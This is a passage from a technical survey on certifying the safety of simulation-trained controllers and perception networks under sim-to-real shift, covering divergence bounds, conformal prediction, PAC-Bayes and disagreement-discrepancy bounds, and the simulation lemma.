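How much this matters depends on the kind of mismatch. The next table compares two mismatches from earlier, treating each as the only difference between the simulator and the world. In the first, every real car stops 1 cm closer to the obstacle than its simulated counterpart. In the second, 10% of real roads are wet, instead of the simulator's 2%.

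| Discrepancy | Value, 1 cm closer | Bound | Value, wetter roads | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0040 | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 8.0 × 10⁻² |
| Hellinger | 0.0035 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 3.3 × 10⁻² |
| KL | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.084 | 1.5 × 10⁻² |
| Chi-squared | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.33 | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Density ratio | 1.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The 1 cm shift changes the likelihood of a typical run by about 1%. Total variation averages changes of this size, while KL, chi-squared and the squared Hellinger distance depend on their squares, which are about a hundred times smaller. All the bounds except total variation therefore certify the controller, which is an advantage for a simulator with many tiny errors. With the wetter roads, only the capped ratio certifies the controller, and the ratio's bound of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ covers the case in which every simulated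 collision happened on a wet road.

These results assume that the engineer knows the discrepancy exactly. The cap also risks making the reasoning circular. By the two-coin argument, the bound depends only on q/p, the ratio for the event "collision". Simply assuming that no run is more than three times likelier in the real world than in simulation therefore amounts to assuming that p_real is at most 3 · p_sim.

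A cap is useful when it comes from another source, such as road surveys. If surveys show that wet roads are five times as common in reality as in the simulator, and the simulated physics is right for every road, the cap on complete runs is also 5. But caps for separate conditions multiply, so if real runs are also twice as likely as simulated ones to take place at night, independently of the weather, the cap rises to 10 and the bound to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is too high.

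In *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) set the cap from data. They assume covariate shift and estimate the ratios and their maximum, B, from unlabelled inputs in the two settings. An older method discards source examples at random until the rest match the target, which keeps only about one in every B examples. Almeida and colleagues instead keep every example and weight its loss, though B still affects the result because it determines the range of the weighted losses. For a safety case, the weak point is the estimate of B, since a sample can easily miss the rare condition with the largest ratio.

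### Failures that the simulator never produces

Every argument for ratio limits requires that any failure that can happen in the world have a positive probability in the simulator. Engineers can rarely check this condition, which mathematicians call absolute continuity.

Suppose a brake line bursts in one real run in a million and causes a collision, and the simulator has no model of burst brake lines but is otherwise identical to reality. The real failure rate is higher by only 10⁻⁶, but w is infinite for runs in which a brake line bursts. The largest ratio, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence are then all infinite, so no set defined by a finite radius in any of these measures contains the real distribution.

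Total variation and Hellinger distance stay finite, and both give bounds low enough to certify the controller. Total variation is 10⁻⁶, which gives a bound of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The Hellinger distance is about 0.0007, which gives a bound of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

The difference comes from how fast f grows. Where the simulator assigns zero probability, each unit of real-world probability adds the limit of f(t)/t, as t grows, to the divergence. (The definitions in the first table omit this term because they assume absolute continuity.) The limit is infinite for KL, where f(t)/t grows like ln t, and for chi-squared, where it grows even faster. For total variation and the squared Hellinger distance, the limit is ½. The property that makes KL and chi-squared better for rare failures therefore also makes them infinite when the simulator is missing a failure mode. Cauchois and colleagues restrict their main theorems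 to functions for which the limit is infinite.

Reversing the order of the distributions in the KL divergence makes it finite again in this example but also removes the advantage. At a reversed KL divergence of 0.01, the worst-case failure rate is 1.0 × 10⁻², about the same as for total variation.

Giving the missing failure a tiny simulated probability is not enough either. If the simulator produces a burst brake line once in 10¹² runs, the largest likelihood ratio is a million. The chi-squared divergence is then about 1, which gives a bound of 4.1 × 10⁻³. The KL divergence is much less affected, at 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio.

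None of this would be visible in the data, because a million simulated runs contain no burst brake line and 1,000 real runs almost certainly contain none either. A classifier trained on these runs to estimate density ratios would give finite values, although the true maximum ratio is infinite.

Engineers can keep the likelihood ratio small for failures they know about by simulating them more often than they happen in reality. If a brake line bursts in one of every 100,000 simulated runs but at most one in a million real ones, the ratio for these runs is at most 0.1. Simulating bursts this often raises p_sim by up to 10⁻⁵.

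For unknown failures, a mixed bound is safer. Suppose the ratio is at most B except on a set of runs with real probability at most ε. Real failures outside that set have a probability of at most B · p_sim, and those inside it add at most ε, so:

p_real ≤ B · p_sim + ε

With B = 3, the braking controller can tolerate an ε of up to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about one run in 20,000. The simulator can't provide evidence for ε, because the exceptions include anything its designers forgot to include in it.

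### Hellinger certificates for black-box models

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses Hellinger sets to bound the error of large neural networks. The Hellinger bound requires a known maximum for the loss but, unlike Wasserstein certificates, no limit on the slope of the network or the loss. It depends on the mean and variance of the loss on source data, so it can be computed without access to the network's internals.

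The proof treats the square roots of the two densities as vectors of length 1. Their inner product is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the Hellinger distance. The matrix of inner products between these vectors and a third one, which includes the loss, cannot have a negative determinant, and this limits how large the average loss can be on the target. For the zero-one loss the result is:

q ≤ p + 2(1 − ρ²) · √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) · √(p(1 − p)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²) · (1 − 2p)

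This is the sine formula from the two-coin argument, written out. The bound is therefore exact, meaning that some distribution at distance ρ has this error rate.

Weber and colleagues computed certificates at 99% confidence for image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for language models on Yelp reviews and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They describe the result for the ImageNet model, EfficientNet-B7, as the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind at that scale. They plot the certified values over a range of distances. For a classifier with a 5% error rate, the formula gives a bound of 8.5% at a Hellinger distance of 0.05, before sampling error. That bound is less than double the error rate, while the braking controller's bound at the same distance is about 330 times its failure rate.

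The paper tests label shift, where class frequencies change but each class looks the same, using 100,000 random class distributions for CIFAR-10 and Yelp. Some of these distributions removed classes or added unseen ones. The measured errors stayed within the certified limits, usually with a clear gap. The paper attributes the gap to two causes. Random shifts are rarely the worst ones, and a Hellinger set also contains many distributions that changing class frequencies could not produce.

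Weber and colleagues tested covariate shift on handwritten digits. In the source data the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and in the target data the colours were swapped. The classifier separated the two groups perfectly in the source data by relying on colour, so it failed on the target data. They then mixed the two datasets in varying proportions.

This failure mode is missing from the source, since no source image has swapped colours. If 10% of the images in a mixture are swapped, its Hellinger distance from the source is √(1 − √0.9), or about 0.23, and the certified error is exactly 10%. A classifier that gets every swapped digit wrong has that error rate, so the certificate is as tight as possible. KL, chi-squared and the capped ratio would all be infinite. But calculating the Hellinger distance required knowing the fraction of swapped images, which already equals the certified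 error.

Weber and colleagues could calculate the distance in these tests because they had created the shifts. For the general certificates, they varied the radius and left the reader to choose it. They note that unlabelled data could in principle reveal the distance under covariate shift, but that estimating it in practice remains "largely an open problem".

Their allowance for sampling error is also too crude for rare failures. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which for a million runs at 99% confidence adds about 1.6 × 10⁻³ to the average loss, sixteen times the braking controller's requirement. Putting the exact binomial bound into the sine formula avoids this problem.

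### Conformal prediction and its robust version

Engineers can also fix an acceptable failure rate first and then work out how cautious a system's predictions must be. Conformal prediction does this for any trained model. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) gives the standard procedure:

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the predicted gap minus the actual gap.
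2. Calculate the score for n calibration examples that the model has not seen in training.
3. Set the threshold to the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

With n = 999 calibration runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. The score of a new run is at most the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, and if there are no ties, this probability exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). The proof uses only ranks, because the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions. This requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Simulated calibration runs and a new real run are not exchangeable if the simulator differs from the world.

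Coverage can fall far below its target. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) tests networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. Training and calibration used synthetic images, and the target coverage was 90%. For one version of the network, coverage of the orientation on real images was only 9–13% on the "sunlamp" set and 21–27% on the "lightbox" set. Restoring 90% coverage on the sunlamp images would require a range of orientations five to six times as wide, which would include about 78% of all possible orientations.

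Cauchois and colleagues correct for such a shift by reversing the two-coin calculation. They require the worst coverage within the ambiguity set to be 1 − α and solve for the threshold. They show that this threshold is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, taken at a level higher than 1 − α that depends only on α, the divergence and the radius ρ. For total variation, this level is 1 − α + ρ, apart from a small correction for sample size, so a target of 80% with a radius of 0.1 requires the 90% quantile.

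For total variation, the radius must be smaller than α, since no finite threshold can guarantee more than 100% coverage. The sunlamp images fail this condition. Coverage fell from about 90% to at most 13%, so the total variation distance between simulated and real scores was at least about 0.77, while α was 0.1.

Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius from existing validation data. They search for large groups of inputs on which the model's predictions are worst and make the radius big enough to restore coverage there. They reason that future data could plausibly shift as much as the existing data already vary, and they describe the method as heuristic. This argument is weak for a simulator. If all the validation runs are simulated, their variety reflects the range of simulated situations, but none of them includes the brake delay that the simulator omits.

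They tested the method on new test sets that other researchers had built by repeating the procedures used to create CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Standard conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust version gave higher coverage with every method of choosing the radius, and its prediction sets were not much larger.

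Another experiment used nine standard regression data sets, reweighted to imitate covariate shift, and a fixed chi-squared radius of 0.01. Average coverage stayed above the target on five of them, even though the actual divergence was 0.02 to 0.05 on four of these and 3.65 on the fifth, which violates the theorem's condition in every case. Coverage held because the shifts were not the worst ones possible. Good coverage in a test is therefore little evidence that the radius was large enough.

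### Monitoring control systems while they run

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to complete runs of a controller. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements such as "the aircraft never flies below 60 feet". It gives each run a margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement. Partway through a run, a neural network predicts the rest, and a monitor subtracts a conformal threshold from the predicted margin. If the result is still positive, the run will meet the requirement with the chosen probability, here 80%.

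| Test | Difference between calibration and test runs | Assumed total variation | Quantile used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated F-16 | Standard deviation of the noise 3.5 instead of 3 | 0.142 | 94.2% |
| Simulated Franka arm, margin predicted directly | Starting area of the box moved by 1 cm in two directions | 0.051 | 85.1% |
| Simulated Franka arm, conditions checked separately | Same | 0.076 | 87.6% |

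For the direct method, only the robust version met the 80% target on the F-16. Methods that check each condition separately are more cautious and reached 80% on the F-16 even without the correction. On the arm, their robust versions also covered more than 80% of runs.

Zhao and colleagues estimated each radius from runs of the test distribution itself, using about 800 to 1,000 runs from each setting. They estimated smooth densities of the calibration and test scores, computed the total variation distance between them for each of three kinds of score, and took the largest distance as the radius. They say they did this for validation and that the radius can be a tuning parameter in practice. Estimating the radius this way for a real robot would require hundreds of real runs, and the method makes no allowance for sampling error in the radius.

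Absolute continuity also fails easily for the arm. The paper assumes it for complete trajectories, but moving the starting area by 1 cm puts nearly 10% of the test starts outside the original area. The KL and chi-squared divergences between the trajectory distributions are then infinite, and the total variation distance is about 0.1, which is more than either assumed radius. The bound can still hold because it only requires the distributions of scores to be close, and the scores do not include the starting position.

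*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to swarms of simulated drones. The test drones flew at a reference speed of 5.9 instead of 6, a change of less than 2%. The radii, again estimated from test runs, were 0.172 for monitoring one drone in a swarm of five, and 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 for requirements on swarms of five, seven and ten. In every case except the swarm of seven, the radius used up most of the permitted failure rate of 0.2. With the correction, the direct method's coverage was centred above the 80% target for the single drone, and without it, coverage fell short for the swarm of five.

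Two papers from 2026 build on the same correction. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* describes a monitor that triggers a safety override when the worst predicted outcome violates a requirement. The method assumes that the test distribution lies within the chosen f-divergence set. *When Environments Shift* gives the total variation correction and another based on the condition of Aolaritei and colleagues, which allows a few large errors. Both corrections take the radius as given.

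For the braking controller, α would be 10⁻⁴, so the total variation radius would have to be below 10⁻⁴. The smallest radius in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, for a box that started 1 cm away in a simulator, is about 500 times that limit.

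## What the bounds come to for perception networks

Domain adaptation theory fits perception networks better than any other part of an autonomous system, but researchers rarely calculated their bounds for an actual network. Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers included a full calculation of its bound.

Of the 25 bounds, 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, usually some version of the joint error λ. The other three use density ratios or an integral probability metric. Two of them also contain a measure of how flexible the class of networks is, which nobody can compute for neural networks. Replacing it with the VC dimension doesn't help, because the VC dimension of common networks grows faster than their number of weights, and the resulting bounds are far above 1.

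### PAC-Bayes bounds

To get numbers at all, Breitholtz and Johansson turned to PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). These bounds cover a random draw from a distribution over networks. The analyst chooses one distribution, the prior, before seeing the data, and another, the posterior, after training. With m labelled images and an accepted chance δ of being wrong, the basic bound is:

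average err_sim ≤ (1/γ) · average observed error + (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

The averages are over networks drawn from the posterior, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes in advance, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. If the posterior and prior are normal distributions with the same variance, each centred on its own set of weights, KL is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance. A larger variance lowers KL but adds noise to the weights, which makes the drawn networks less accurate.

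Training usually moves a network's weights far from their random starting point, so a prior centred there makes KL enormous. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore used part of the data to choose the prior:

1. They trained the network for one pass over a random part of the source data and centred the prior on the resulting weights.
2. They continued training on all the source data for five passes and centred the posterior on the final weights.
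3. They calculated the bound on the images they had not used in step 1.

The bound remains valid because the prior is independent of the images in step 3.

This covers only the source error. To extend it to the target, Breitholtz and Johansson weighted each error by the density ratio w(x) of its image. If B is the largest ratio, dividing the weighted loss by B brings it back between 0 and 1, so the basic bound applies. Multiplying the result by B gives the importance-weighted bound:

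average err_real ≤ (1/γ) · average weighted error + B · (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

They compared it with three others. One adds the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between source and target images to the source error. The other two apply to tasks with two possible answers, where the average error of randomly drawn networks equals half the rate at which two of them disagree plus the rate at which both are wrong. The disagreement rate is halved because exactly one network is wrong whenever two disagree. Disagreement can be measured on unlabelled real images, so only the rate of shared errors has to be inferred from the source. The "multiplicative" bound multiplies the source rate of shared errors by B. The "additive" bound instead adds the change in that rate between source and target, which requires target labels to compute.

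### Four bounds on two favourable tasks

Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks in which covariate shift holds and every target image could also have occurred in the source. In the first, networks classified digits as below 5 or not. The images came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, which has the same digits on patterned backgrounds. The source received one twelfth of the MNIST-M zeros, two twelfths of the ones, and so on, and MNIST images made up the rest of the source. The remaining images formed the target. A zero with a patterned background is therefore 11 times as likely in the target as in the source, which is the largest density ratio.

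In the second task, the networks had to recognise chest X-rays with no finding of disease. The source is the CheXpert collection plus a fifth of the ChestX-ray14 collection, and the target is the rest of ChestX-ray14. The largest ratio is again about 11.

All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks when the priors used no data. Using part of the data for the prior brought some of them below 1. The additive bound was the tightest, but Breitholtz and Johansson needed the target labels to compute it. The importance-weighted bound was nearly as tight, and was the tightest that an analyst could compute without those labels. The multiplicative bound was looser because it multiplies every shared error by 11, including errors on images that are rare in the target. In the fourth bound, the MMD between the images was large from the start, and further training could not reduce it.

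These results depend on favorable conditions. Breitholtz and Johansson mixed the data themselves, so they knew the density ratios exactly, and they warn that even a small error in estimated ratios could have large consequences. The guarantee also covers the average error over randomly drawn networks, while a manufacturer installs only one. With an average error of 5%, one network in ten could still be wrong on half of all images.

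The X-ray task was more favourable still. The target contains no CheXpert images, so their weight is zero, and the weighted error is the error on the roughly 22,400 labelled ChestX-ray14 images in the source. Computing the importance-weighted bound is therefore close to running an ordinary test on labelled target data.

Rendered images also lack the overlap that both tasks have by design. Breitholtz and Johansson cite a result that overlap vanishes in high dimensions even for normal distributions with slightly different means. Suppose an image has 10,000 independent pixel values and the renderer shifts each by a tenth of its standard deviation. Each pixel alone is weak evidence of whether the image is rendered, but a classifier that adds up all the differences would mistake a rendered image for a real one less than once in a million. The density ratios would then be enormous for many real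 images.

Sampling error is a much smaller problem with a simulator. An engineer can render new images after training has finished, so the network is fixed before the test and KL is zero. With B = 11, a million new images, no errors and 95% confidence, the importance-weighted bound would be about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, but justifying the value of B is difficult.

### A critic in place of the joint error

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid density ratios altogether. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as the change, from source to target, in how often they disagree:

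Δ(h, h′) = P_real(h ≠ h′) − P_sim(h ≠ h′)

Let y* be the rule that gives every image its correct label in both settings. Since a network errs exactly where it disagrees with y*, its real error satisfies an identity:

err_real(h) = err_sim(h) + Δ(h, y*)

Nobody can calculate the last term without real labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with the network on source images and to disagree with it on target images. They then assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels:

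Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, critic)

With n_sim labelled source images and n_real unlabelled target images that played no part in training the critic, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

err_real(h) ≤ observed err_sim(h) + observed Δ(h, critic) + √((n_sim + 4n_real) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_sim · n_real))

Like the hypothesis-dependent discrepancy, this discrepancy always involves the network under test. But the bound contains no λ, because the assumption about the critic replaces it.

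The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to make the network appear inaccurate, while the correct labels aren't chosen to do that. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that if real labels were ever the worst possible ones, networks would sometimes have exactly 0% accuracy. They also cite evidence that simple rules applied to a trained network's features can remain accurate after a shift. They therefore use critics that are linear functions of either those features or the network's final class scores.

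A critic that takes only the network's final scores as input cannot distinguish between images that receive the same scores. Suppose a simulator contains no wheelchair users, and the network gives real ones the same scores as an empty pavement. A critic that disagrees with the network about wheelchair users must then also disagree about empty pavements in the simulator, which lowers its discrepancy. The assumption can still hold if the critic disagrees with the network on enough other real images, but it is least secure where the network is confidently wrong.

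The identity also requires one labelling rule to be correct in both settings. In the earlier example of the simulator with the wrong brakes, real and simulated gaps had the same distribution, so the discrepancy would be zero for every critic. Apart from the sampling term, the bound would also be zero, while the real error was 60%. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) derive a more general version for cases where no single rule is correct. It again contains λ, which they note nobody can calculate without target labels.

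### Validity and tightness

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift, including new hospitals, later satellite photographs and artificial blur. They set δ to 1%, so at most 1% of the bounds should have been invalid. The table also includes four earlier methods, which estimate accuracy from a network's confidence and give no guarantee. A result counts as valid if the true error was no higher than predicted.

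| Method | Valid | Average distance from the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Critic using features | 100% | 28.1 percentage points |
| Critic using final scores | 98.9% | 15.0 points |
| Critic using final scores, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 points |
| Four confidence-based estimates | 12% to 30% | 6.7 to 10.6 points |

These are very good results for a method that uses no target labels. The earlier estimates were closer on average but usually too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg also tested those estimates with a safety margin chosen from the other datasets. With a margin aimed at 95% validity, the best estimate was about as tight as the critic's bound and valid 94.4% of the time, but it underestimated the error by almost 9 points when it failed.

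The table leaves out networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make the features of source and target images hard to tell apart. For those networks, only 75% of the bounds from final scores were valid. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this problem. The rule "the network and the critic agree" separates source from target images with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2, so training that prevents this separation also keeps the critic's discrepancy small, without necessarily reducing the network's real error.

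Mishra and Liu tried to tighten the bound by preventing the critic from disagreeing on target images that resemble source images. They trained a separator to identify these images and assumed that the network is at least as accurate on them as on the source images they resemble. In their rerun of the tests, the average distance fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of invalid bounds rose from 1.1% to 6.6%, at a setting that should have allowed 1%.

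One of the datasets, VisDA, matches the simulator problem directly, because its source images are renderings of objects and its two target sets contain real photographs. Rosenfeld and Garg report no separate averages for it, so the figures in the table mostly describe other kinds of shift. The VisDA network was also trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, before it was trained on the renderings. Its features therefore already reflected real images, which probably made the shift easier than for a network trained only in simulation.

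An engineer with labelled target images can sometimes confirm the assumption about the critic afterwards. Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on shifts with at least 500 target images, at a very strict confidence level. They confirmed it for 55.7% of shifts when the critic used features and 25.7% when it used final scores. The remaining cases were undecided. Because the same labels let the engineer measure the error directly, the check is useful mainly for judging whether to trust the method on future shifts.

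### When the critic's discrepancy is too small

A poorly trained critic makes the bound lower than it should be. Suppose a network errs on 2% of rendered images and 12% of real ones, so the discrepancy of the correct labels is 10%. If the critic reaches a discrepancy of only 6%, the bound before allowing for sampling error is 8%, which is below the true error of 12%. The HΔH-divergence had the same problem when the search for a separator failed. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen, and unlabelled data can give only a rough warning when it does. When Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critic to too few features, it took longer to learn to agree with the network on source images. They based a "validity score" on this pattern. The score roughly tracks how far the bound lies above or below the true error, but they call it "by no means perfect".

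Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, show that the usual training method can cause such a shortfall even with unlimited data. Ideally, a critic disagrees with the network on every image that is more likely in the target than in the source, and agrees on all others. But disagreement is either 0 or 1, and training requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the critic's weights, so researchers minimise a smooth loss instead.

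With K classes and the loss that Rosenfeld and Garg used, the best critic disagrees with the network only on images that are more than 2(K − 1)/K times as likely in the target as in the source. For ten classes this factor is 1.8, so the critic wrongly agrees on every image that is between 1 and 1.8 times as likely. Marchant and colleagues prove that such losses are inconsistent for more than two classes: a critic can minimise the loss perfectly without reaching the largest discrepancy. For two classes the factor is 1, so a network that only reports whether a pedestrian is in view would not be affected.

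Their replacement loss is −ln(1 − q), where q is the probability that the critic assigns to the network's answer. It penalises agreement without specifying which other answer the critic should give, and they prove that it is consistent for any number of classes. They repeated the earlier experiments with 130 combinations of network and shift, and the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than the old one in almost 80% of cases. For domain-adversarial networks, the number of invalid bounds fell from 13 to 6. With either loss, the bounds still failed more often than guaranteed when δ was small.

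Marchant and colleagues also tested the bounds on target images altered to make the bounds fail. They changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range so that the network made more errors but the critic still agreed with it. The table shows four of their 17 source-target pairs.

| Target images | Share attacked | Actual error | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, Marchant and colleagues' loss |
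|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 test set | None | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| | Half | 35.7% | 20.2% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered colour saturation | None | 8.8% | 15.4% | 37.6% |
| | Half | 29.0% | 14.3% | 31.6% |
| Familiar categories, new subtypes (Entity-13) | None | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| | Half | 69.7% | 44.9% | 47.0% |
| Clip art, after training on product images | None | 61.9% | 100% | 100% |
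| | Half | 73.0% | 100% | 100% |

When a quarter of the images were attacked, the actual error exceeded the older bound in 6 of the 17 pairs and the newer one in 2. The newer bound did better even though the attack was designed against the newer loss. Marchant and colleagues ran each attack only once and caution against comparing individual pairs.

The newer bound was more reliable but looser. Without any attack, it was 100% for 7 of the 17 pairs, and it still failed on Entity-13. A better training loss can bring the critic closer to the largest discrepancy its class allows, but it cannot ensure that this discrepancy exceeds that of the correct labels.

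An engineer who repeatedly adjusts a renderer until the critic's discrepancy falls is selecting for a small bound, as an attacker would, even though the simulator's errors are not deliberate attacks. The adjustments may remove the differences that the critic can detect and leave the ones that matter. Marchant and colleagues left VisDA out of the attack experiments because they considered its shift similar to that of another dataset.

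### From images to collisions

The braking controller is allowed to collide in at most one run in 10,000. If a single wrong image can cause a collision, the earlier limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per image applies. The 14.3% bound in the table above is invalid, and the smallest valid one, 15.4%, is more than 400,000 times that limit. Better bounds alone would not meet the limit, because the network's actual error in that case was 8.8%.

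A braking system can usually tolerate some wrong images. Suppose a collision requires at least k wrong images in the same run. If the error rate averages ε over all the images in real runs, the average run contains 300ε wrong images. Runs that end in a collision contain at least k each, so:

p_real ≤ 300ε / k

This bound allows errors to be dependent, but it assumes that every collision involves at least k perception errors, which excludes failures such as weak brakes.

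| Wrong images needed for a collision | Largest ε that certifies 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 30 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 300 | 10⁻⁴ |

A bound of 15.4% would be about 1,500 times too large even if a collision happened only when the network misread every image in a run.

The collision rate depends heavily on how errors cluster. Suppose a network misses the obstacle in 1% of images, and the car collides after 30 misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the obstacle in 30 given images would be 10⁻⁶⁰, so a collision would practically never happen. But consecutive images show the same obstacle in the same light. If the network misses one obstacle in every hundred throughout the run and always detects the rest, 1% of runs end in a collision. Both cases have the same error rate per image, and the bounds in this section don't distinguish between them.

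An average error rate over all images can also be low when a network makes the errors that matter most. If only one image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian, a network that never reports one can have an error rate of 0.1%. An engineer could calculate a separate bound for images with pedestrians, but selecting those images from real recordings requires labels.

Correlation between images also weakens the statistics, because the sampling term in Rosenfeld and Garg's theorem assumes independent images. The braking example has 1,000 real runs, which give 300,000 real images. If these were independent, the sampling term would be about 0.3% at Rosenfeld and Garg's setting of δ = 1%, even with unlimited rendered images. Taking one image from each run makes independence plausible but raises the term to 4.8%. Reducing it to 10⁻⁴ would take about 230 million independent real images.

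Finally, the real images must come from the system that the engineer wants to certify. Recordings made with a human driver show what the camera sees when someone brakes in time. If the network misses an obstacle, the car gets closer to it, and the next images may be unlike any in the recordings.

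## Controllers in closed loop: how small model errors add up over a run

Standard domain adaptation compares two fixed distributions of inputs, but the braking controller has no fixed distribution because its actions help determine what it observes next. Suppose the simulated brakes grip slightly harder than the real ones. After one step, the real car is a little faster than the simulated one and a little closer to the obstacle. The controller then receives a different input and may give a different command, so the next inputs differ too. By step 200 the two cars can be in quite different situations, even though the simulator made only a small error in each step.

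A discrepancy between the simulator and the real system measured with one controller may not hold for another. Engineers can still compare the two one step at a time by putting both in the same state, giving both the same command and measuring how much the next states differ. They then need a way to convert the error per step into a failure probability per run.

### Pairing simulated and real runs

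Let the state include everything that affects the next step, such as distance, speed, brake pressure and road surface. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all states and commands, between the next state in the simulator and the next state in the world. Two distributions at this distance share at least 1 − ε of their probability. A mathematician can therefore draw a pair of next states, one from each distribution, that are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. This technique is called coupling, and it extends to whole runs:

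1. The simulated car and the real car start in the same state.
2. Since the states are the same, the controller gives both cars the same command. Their next states are identical with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. As long as the cars stay together, step 2 applies again. After T steps, the two runs are identical throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ.
4. A real collision can have a safe simulated partner only if the two runs separated at some point.

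This gives the bound:

p_real ≤ p_sim + 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

The added term is never more than Tε. For the 300 steps of the braking controller, it has these values:

| Total variation per step, ε | Added failure probability per run |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 26% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.3% |
| 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Only the last row meets the requirement. In any state, the simulator's next step may differ from the real one with a probability of at most about one in 3.6 million. The bound also assumes that simulated and real runs start from the same distribution of conditions. The mismatch in wet roads would add 0.08 to the bound.

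If the controller uses a camera, ε must also cover differences in the perception network's output between simulation and reality. Comparing outputs has an advantage over comparing images, because rendered and real images can look different as long as the network gives the same estimates with the same probabilities.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, has a similar result called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study how errors in a learned model affect the rewards that the model predicts. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts for a fraction γ as much. If the model has the right rewards but its transitions are off by up to ε, the predicted total is wrong by at most:

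γε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective length of the run, so the error grows with the square of the length. One factor of length is the number of steps at which the model and the world can diverge, and the other is the number of later rewards that the divergence can affect. A collision can happen only once per run, so for a failure probability the second factor is 1 and the error grows linearly, as in the coupling bound.

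*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, a 2023 text, states the lemma in two parts. The first bounds the error by the distance between the two distributions of complete runs, as the total variation bound does. The second splits that distance into errors at each step.

Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the original lemma is loose for long runs. Its proof adds another fraction ε of misplaced probability at every step, even when the total exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the model's distribution and the true one, and prove that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of it. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 2%, their bound on the error is 66, while the original lemma's is 198, even though the total reward cannot exceed 100.

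Lobel and Parr also prove that their bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions. In their example, one model stays in a rewarding state forever, while the other has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. For the braking controller, the equivalent is a simulator with perfect brakes and a real car whose brakes fail permanently with probability ε at each step. If every brake failure leads to a collision, the coupling bound is exact. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress must come from training better simulators rather than tighter analysis of the gap.

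For rare failures, 1 − (1 − ε)³⁰⁰ is hardly an improvement on 300ε. At ε = 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, the two differ by less than one part in 10,000.

A more useful refinement replaces the largest error with an average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the total variation over the states the controller visits in the model. The same argument works for failures:

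p_real ≤ p_sim + sum over steps of the average total variation at the states that simulated runs reach

If only one simulated run in 100,000 passes through a state, and only once, that state adds at most 10⁻⁵ to the bound, however wrong the simulator is there. The engineer can find out which states matter from simulation alone, but needs real data to measure the error in them. The average error over all 300 steps must also stay below 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

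### What feedback corrects

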